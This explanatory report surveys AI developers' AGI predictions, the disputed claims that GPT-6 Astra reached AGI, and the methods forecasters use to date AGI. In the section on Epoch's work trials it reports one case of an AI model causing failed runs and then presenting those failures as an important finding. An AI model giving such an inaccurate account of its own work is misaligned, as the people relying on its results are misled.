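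### Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI because he considers it imprecise and too associated with science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he used the term "powerful AI" instead. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It could use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at once. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would far exceed most definitions of AGI and come close to superintelligence.

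Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei stood by his short timeline at Davos, where he and Hassabis spoke in a World Economic Forum session titled *The Day After AGI*. He wrote that month that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. His earliest date is therefore about a year later than it was in 2024, while Hassabis's has recently moved closer.

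In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and release it responsibly as open source, meaning that anyone could download and modify it. Eighteen months later the aim had become personal superintelligence. In a short essay titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", citing glimpses of Meta's systems improving themselves, which he described as slow but undeniable. He thought the rest of the decade would probably decide whether the technology empowered individuals or replaced them. He was also more guarded about openness than before, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

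Meta published a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in 2026. In it, Zuckerberg says people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He contrasts Meta with laboratories that build AI mainly for companies and governments, and argues that whoever leads will shift the balance of power towards its own customers. Neither essay defines superintelligence by a test or a list of abilities. Some of his examples, such as inventing new drugs, may require abilities that no person has, but a good human assistant could do others, such as planning recipes for a child who likes baking. Meta could therefore announce that it had delivered personal superintelligence without building anything Bostrom would call superintelligence.

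Microsoft started late because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until their settlement of October 2025. Nine days after the settlement, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who ran Microsoft's consumer AI division, announced a superintelligence team. Its aim was "humanist superintelligence", his term for very advanced AI that serves people, stays within set limits and tends to concentrate on particular problems, with medicine as a leading example. Unlike most of the other companies, Microsoft is deliberately giving up some generality and autonomy. Suleyman set no date, but in February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks in white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months.

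### Musk, Amazon and the Chinese developers

Elon Musk makes the boldest predictions. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In December 2025 he said that AGI would come in 2026. His company, xAI, has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

Amazon uses the term mainly as a label. The organisation that builds its Nova models is called Amazon AGI, and in December 2024 it opened a laboratory in San Francisco to develop agents that could act in the digital and physical worlds. The announcement gave no date for AGI. David Luan, who first led the laboratory, described AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they wanted on a computer. This definition is less demanding than OpenAI's, which requires a system to outperform people at their work, not just help them do it.

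In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. He said it might take two, five or ten years but would happen within our lifetimes. He admitted that his staff disagreed about how to get there. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty but only a starting point, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. He expected this to come in stages, with AI first learning from people, then acting on their behalf, and finally improving itself and surpassing them.

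The table gives each developer's latest clearly dated statement, or the nearest thing to one.

| Developer | Term | Date given, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | End of 2026 (August 2026) | Due in weeks; Altman is the judge |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | 2028 or 2029 (later in 2026) | Not yet due |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | One to two years, or considerably longer (January 2026) | Earliest date is January 2027 |
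| Meta | Personal superintelligence | "The next few years" (2026) | Too vague to score |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | None for the goal; most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months (February 2026) | Due between February and August 2027 |
| xAI | AGI | 2026 (December 2025) | Due in weeks |
| Amazon | AGI | None in its 2024 announcement | Nothing to score |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Two, five or ten years (July 2024) | Shortest date has passed |
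| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | None in the 2025 speech | Nothing to score |

### How the predictions have fared so far

Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be "smarter than any single human" by the end of 2025 is the clearest failure, because it was wrong on any reasonable reading of that phrase. By then the best systems could beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but GPT-5 still could not retain a memory from one day to the next.

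In 2023, Hassabis forecast very general systems within "the next few years". The forecast came true, but it was an easy one, because the time frame was loose and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued within months that such systems already existed.

Altman's prediction for 2025 is harder to judge. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce, as Futurism reported. Brockman later told Kantrowitz that the models released around December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of a programmer's tasks to about 80%. If so, agents joined the workforce in software at the end of the year. But Brockman also conceded in April 2026 that Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, was still quite hard for anyone else to use. The prediction was roughly right for programmers but too early for most other occupations.

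OpenAI has done better with a narrower target. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an AI system that worked at the level of a research intern by September 2026. According to 爱范儿's account of TIME's August interviews, OpenAI demonstrated a system that could do work that would take a junior AI researcher a week. The demonstration was on time and close to what Altman had described, but because OpenAI ran it, it is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds.

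The next two deadlines, Altman's and Musk's, are at the end of this month. Altman can hardly miss his, because he promised a system that he himself would consider AGI, and by September Brockman already thought OpenAI had one. Musk didn't make himself the judge, so his statement could more easily be judged wrong, but that will depend on which definition of AGI people apply to the models of 2026.

### Why they want it, and what it costs

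Some of the founders were aiming for AGI long before they had much money. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he had been working towards it for more than 30 years. The investors he approached were confused by DeepMind's business plan, and the company began with a couple of million dollars and founders who took no salary. For months, its first game-playing system could not win a single point at Pong.

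The oddity of the goal also helped OpenAI recruit. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman said that the company's original pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI". He said the idea was so heretical that it put off 99% of people but attracted talented, original thinkers, often for less money than competitors offered. By 2026 the goal was no longer unusual enough to attract people this way, and companies competed through pay and aggressive hiring. According to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*, Meta systematically recruited researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

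Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together expect more than half a trillion dollars of capital spending in 2026. Meta's budget is about $145 billion, The Next Web reports, and most of it goes on data centres. At the start of the year Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion, which also pays for warehouses and delivery, and Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Alibaba's plans are much smaller. In early 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years, and Wu later said that it would spend more.

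AGI helps justify this spending because existing sales often can't. In *Our principles*, Altman admits that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and he explains the purchases by a belief in future prosperity for everyone. Brockman gives a more practical reason, which is that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power for its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly because of this shortage. Brockman also argues that bigger training runs help at every later stage, because a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes as it practises and so learns faster.

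If Brockman is right about demand, much of the investment would be useful even if AGI never came, because companies can use data centres to answer ordinary customers' questions as well as to train new models. The risk to each company depends on how far it has spent ahead of its income. Meta and Alphabet can pay for much of their construction from advertising. OpenAI has no comparable business, so it depends more on investors believing that something much more valuable is coming soon.

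Competition adds to the pressure. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research institute like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. Researchers could have used specialised systems to cure diseases in the meantime. Then chatbots turned out to be a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. He said the result is the most ferocious competition the technology industry has seen, and a company that takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to one that doesn't.

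DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is a partial exception. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that it had no immediate plans to raise any. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips were what held it back. DeepSeek chose to pursue AGI even though it had no investors to persuade, which suggests that fundraising is not the only reason companies talk about AGI.

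### Is it marketing?

Some of the companies' own leaders say so. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become a marketing term, and he suggested at Stanford that some of his peers were much too certain in public and might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. Altman has called AGI an ill-defined marketing term at best, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he was already complaining about the word in January 2025, when he called it "very sloppy" and said that people could apply it to any of the five levels OpenAI used to track its progress. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him telling CNBC that August that it was "not a super useful term", though he used it to make a prediction a year later.

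OpenAI also uses the term AGI to describe its products. Brockman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT would become "your personal AGI" and that a planned app would let people "experience the power of AGI". Later in the same interview, he said OpenAI had not quite built AGI yet.

Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", by which he meant the new era that AGI would bring. He told Semafor that his team had debated the line and that he wanted to be authentic about what he thought. He told Axios that he had chosen somewhat provocative words to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. Both explanations could be true, and the line was also good publicity for Google.

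Critics of Meta quoted by The Next Web suspect that "personal superintelligence" is a new name for Meta's existing business, which depends on holding people's attention and knowing a great deal about them. An agent with access to someone's health, finances and relationships would know far more than Meta does now. Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode, and outsiders will be able to check that promise once the product exists.

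The leaders may still believe what they say. Hassabis and Altman were both aiming for AGI when it made them look foolish, and it is hard to see what they stood to gain from pretending. But their forecasts could be honest and still predict AGI too early, because people who join a company to build it probably already think it is achievable, and they then spend their days with others who agree.

Their recent record is better than that suggests. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, but more accurate than the outside experts and professional forecasters, who had expected too little progress. Company leaders have an advantage because they see unreleased models months before anyone else and partly control what is released and when. This advantage helps much less when they predict a date several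 years away, or a goal whose definition they can change.

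## Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Four days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

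### Two claims and no test

Brockman was less definite than the headlines. He told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quotes a report in The New Stack. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was unsure which model would qualify, saying that the previous one, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes Altman as saying that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

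Huang's post also promoted Nvidia's products. The Free Press Journal reports that he credited the company's hardware, saying that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI has a motive too, because it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

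In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, looked for evidence behind the two statements. It quoted Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and observed that neither he nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some of these tests need a body, such as the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The society found relevant results for Astra on several of the tests and no direct evaluation on others.

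### Games without instructions

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark based on Chollet's learning definition. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Before launch, the benchmark's makers had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. This standard is stricter than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who failed.

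ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The choice of harness made a very large difference, as shown by the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
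|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff had thought that a machine might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person.

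OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, when its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. With its reasoning retained, Sol finished all six. Critics objected less to the change than to how people used the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

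Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the headline figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page. Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting numbers to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the best score. In this case, both figures match runs that ARC Prize published, one at maximum effort and one at high. Choosing the better run makes the model look slightly better, but a difference of 1.3 points doesn't affect whether Astra is AGI.

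The choice of harness matters much more. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it too.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning after Astra's 99.9%, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small, each action always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal, which is rarely true of a job. Other independent tests showed much less progress. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general reasoning, the same as its predecessor, Sol, and below rival models from Anthropic and Meta. Anyone who says AGI arrived with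 Astra has to explain why it did not arrive earlier, with Sol or one of those rivals.

### Paid work

Tests of paid work are closer to the economic definition. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis among the fields. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's work on the same project. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good, so a nearly finished animation gets no credit.

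When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra. Astra, the model Brockman and Huang had in mind, therefore failed to match the professional on almost four projects in five, and two months later its competitor Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high.

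Human-level performance on this index is probably below 100%, because a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. But the projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because somebody has already decided what the client needs, gathered the files and written the brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the index for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

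In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the criteria they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October the leading models, Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

But Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, it put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read.

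Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The models failed every task partly because Epoch removes tasks that AI can already do. It had dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began making acceptable charts on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that work.

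### Proofs, some from models nobody can buy

In 2026 AI did mathematics that no person had managed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the 23rd, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the terms, while the permanent adds them all. Efficient methods exist for computing the determinant even for large grids, but the proofs show that no comparably efficient sequence of additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

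In the same month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Some of the year's results came from models that the public cannot use. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra put the proof into a checkable form and verified it. PSI's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum computing conjecture from 2008, according to Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with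 what several have done. A single system with Astra's game scores, Fable 5.2's freelance work and an internal model's proofs would be close to a general intelligence, but nobody has built one.

The proofs are also stronger evidence of ability than of generality. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so an AI system can discard failed attempts and try again. No program can reliably check whether a chart is cluttered or a research plan misses the point. This would explain how models of the same generation could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and still fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

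### What critics say is missing

Continual learning is the most important gap under the learning definition. Epoch AI tests a limited form of it by having models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, eight times for practice and then twice for a score. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that models learned from the experience. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has seen frontier models outscore the median human on average and occasionally match the top players. But high scores alone don't show that models improve with practice, since a strong model may start out good at the game.

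Brockman replies that it doesn't matter how a system remembers. He told Stratechery that developers could build memory into the model or have it write things down on a scratchpad, and that the scratchpad had proved astonishingly effective. The ARC-AGI-3 results only partly support this. The standard harness is in effect a scratchpad, and at maximum effort Astra scored 36 points lower with it than when it could also keep its reasoning. If relying on written notes hurts performance that much in a small game, it is likely to hurt more over a year in a job.

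Only some definitions of AGI include physical work, and models are now better at it than the critics might expect. On RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and outperformed most systems designed to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Astra scored 29.8%. A simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen or building site difficult, so the coffee test remains a fair challenge.

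Judgment on open-ended tasks is harder to measure, but several sources report the same weakness. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology, such as overestimating how new an idea is (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement.

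OpenAI's figures for its own laboratory are better. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%. Even so, the company concluded that people were still central to AI development.

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, gives the most sympathetic account of these failures in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there and calls it "jagged" AGI because its abilities are still uneven. When he told Fable 5.2 to start a business, it read public records from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. It also wrote an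 original research paper, which grew to 182 pages because the model answered each criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for an engaging website about a famous poetry course, the first version was accurate but joyless.

Mollick notes that Fable fixed the website's faults within minutes once he pointed them out, and he wonders whether he should have given clearer instructions. Unclear instructions are a fair explanation for faults that are a matter of taste, but they weren't the problem in Epoch's failed pilot experiment. A system also can't replace an expert if it needs that expert to notice its mistakes.

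Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had devised. They agreed that success at eight of its ten varied tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game, writing a legal brief without inventing cases and translating written proofs into a form a computer can check. Others call for a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery.

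AI can already translate proofs, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the video game is within reach. The creative tasks look harder. In November 2026, Mowshowitz, who follows new models closely, still considered AI remarkably bad at writing. A system that failed on both the book and the screenplay would have to pass everything else, including the Nobel-quality discovery. Hardly any person could pass eight of the ten either, so failing this test shows that a system is not a universal genius, not that it falls short of an ordinary adult.

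Walsh sets a much lower bar. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

The novelist Robin Sloan thinks the critics should concede that AGI has arrived. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan (2026) imagines showing the models of 2026 to the OpenAI researchers who had just published their work on an early language model, before ChatGPT existed, and has no doubt that they would call it AGI. He is probably right about their reaction, and it is a good argument against anyone who quietly raises the standard every year. But OpenAI had already written its economic definition of AGI into its charter by then, and that definition requires more than an impressive demonstration.

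### A verdict under each definition

AGI has not arrived under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. In the best published result, a model matched or beat professionals on about two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, all of them digital and already specified by someone else. The score has risen fast enough that Fable 5.2 or a successor may soon pass half, but the projects would still exclude nursing, building, and office work that nobody can specify in a brief.

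Under the cognitive definition, the answer depends on the wording. If AGI means matching a typical adult at most cognitive tasks, the best models of late 2026 probably qualify, at least for tasks a person can finish in one sitting at a computer. This standard is roughly what Legg calls minimal AGI, and it is also the most defensible reading of what Brockman and Huang said. If AGI requires all human cognitive abilities, as it does in Hassabis's definition, the models' weakness at lasting learning is enough to rule them out.

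Astra came closest to the learning definition in one respect, because it mastered unfamiliar games with less trial and error than most of the people who completed them. But ARC Prize's version of the definition covers any skill a person can learn, and there is no comparable evidence for skills that take weeks of practice or have no fixed goal. Astra was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which lowers its rating on Chollet's formula. On current evidence, Astra does not meet this definition either. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation, which ARC-AGI-3 does not cover.

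## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how do they arrive at a date?

Forecasters first have to turn a definition of AGI into an event that others could later check. Some then ask AI researchers when they expect that event. Others ask people who have forecast well in the past, extend a measured trend or build a mathematical model. Most report a median forecast, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Someone with a median of 2035 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never.

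Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models had all moved earlier over five years but were still decades apart. Forecasters often disagree even when they use the same definition and evidence, and many are also predicting the dates of different events.

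### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part.

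One survey of AI researchers asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As a group, they gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without disruption. A smaller group surveyed a year earlier had given it a 50% chance by 2060.

The team calculates the 2047 date by fitting a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rises over time, averaging the curves and finding the year when the average reaches 50%. The date is therefore not the answer of a typical respondent. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that some individual answers were only a few years away and others were hundreds of years away.

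Other randomly chosen respondents estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable. AI Impacts defines this as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. This group gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than the 50% date for every task.

Because the team assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views about AI, so the wording probably caused most of the 69-year gap. Any difference in meaning between the questions seems too small to justify it. As 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are bundles of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also includes time for businesses to adopt the technology, but the question was only about what machines could do.

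80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people might keep for humans, or may not have thought carefully. Another likely reason is that people asked about "all occupations" look for the job that would be hardest to automate, while people asked about "every task" don't have a particular job in mind.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. The survey asks some people for the year in which a milestone will reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Both versions should produce consistent answers, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates for a single definition by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individuals differ,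 which would be a fairer summary than either 2047 or 2116 alone.

About 15% of the researchers replied. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, that her team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not dominate. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

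The survey's age is a bigger problem. Respondents answered about a year after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents were very useful. The paper wasn't published in a journal until October 2025, so its publication date may make the forecasts look two years newer than they are. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but a year later she still described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

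A newer but much less representative set of answers comes from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on an exercise in which 413 people made predictions about AI in 2025. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for every task, but cognitive tasks exclude physical work. The participants also chose to take part, presumably because they follow AI closely, so the result doesn't show that researchers in general have changed their minds.

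### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly as the technology changes. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

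For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, from law to graphic design. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. This economic definition is far stricter than the Remote Labor Index's standard, since a system would have to beat nine out of ten professionals in every one of these occupations.

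Panellists first estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. They then assumed this would happen and estimated when. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will agree on AGI this century, to which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but 2057 is a better date than 2050 to compare with an ordinary median forecast.

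*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises questions that ask what panellists will agree on instead of what will happen. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks the panel will argue until 2045 about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. The dispute over OpenAI's claims in September suggests that such a delay is quite likely.

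Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AI, either. As Todd found, they recently underestimated its progress even more than AI experts did.

Metaculus is an online platform where people can register forecasts and revise them as often as they like. About 1,900 people have answered its main question about AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). To count, a single system must meet four conditions, which appear in full in Manifold's copy of the question:

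- It passes a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of test questions that Hendrycks helped to write, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

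Current models should pass the written tests easily, so the date probably depends on the Turing test and the robot. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict, since a system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't build the car. It also considers the definition too lax, since a system could pass without being able to manage a long project or produce an original scientific idea.

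The question can also close if a developer confidently and credibly states that its system meets the conditions. Brockman's claim in September was too vague to count.

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. The median date was July 2032 by mid-2025, 2033 in February 2026, and 8 November 2030 by mid-2026, when the middle half of the probability fell between March 2028 and October 2036. As 80,000 Hours observes, forecasters on the site seem unusually interested in AI, which may be one reason their dates are so much earlier than LEAP's. They are also forecasting a different event, which is harder than LEAP's in one respect because of the model car requirement but doesn't require a system to beat top professionals at their own jobs.

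### Extending the trend in task length

Survey respondents rarely explain how they reached a date, but anyone can check an extrapolation step by step. The most common extrapolation uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance drops to 50%.

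A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

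According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On a newer and larger set of tasks, it has doubled every 131 days (just over four months) since 2023.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. To estimate when a model will reach a longer horizon, a forecaster calculates the number of doublings needed and multiplies it by the doubling time:

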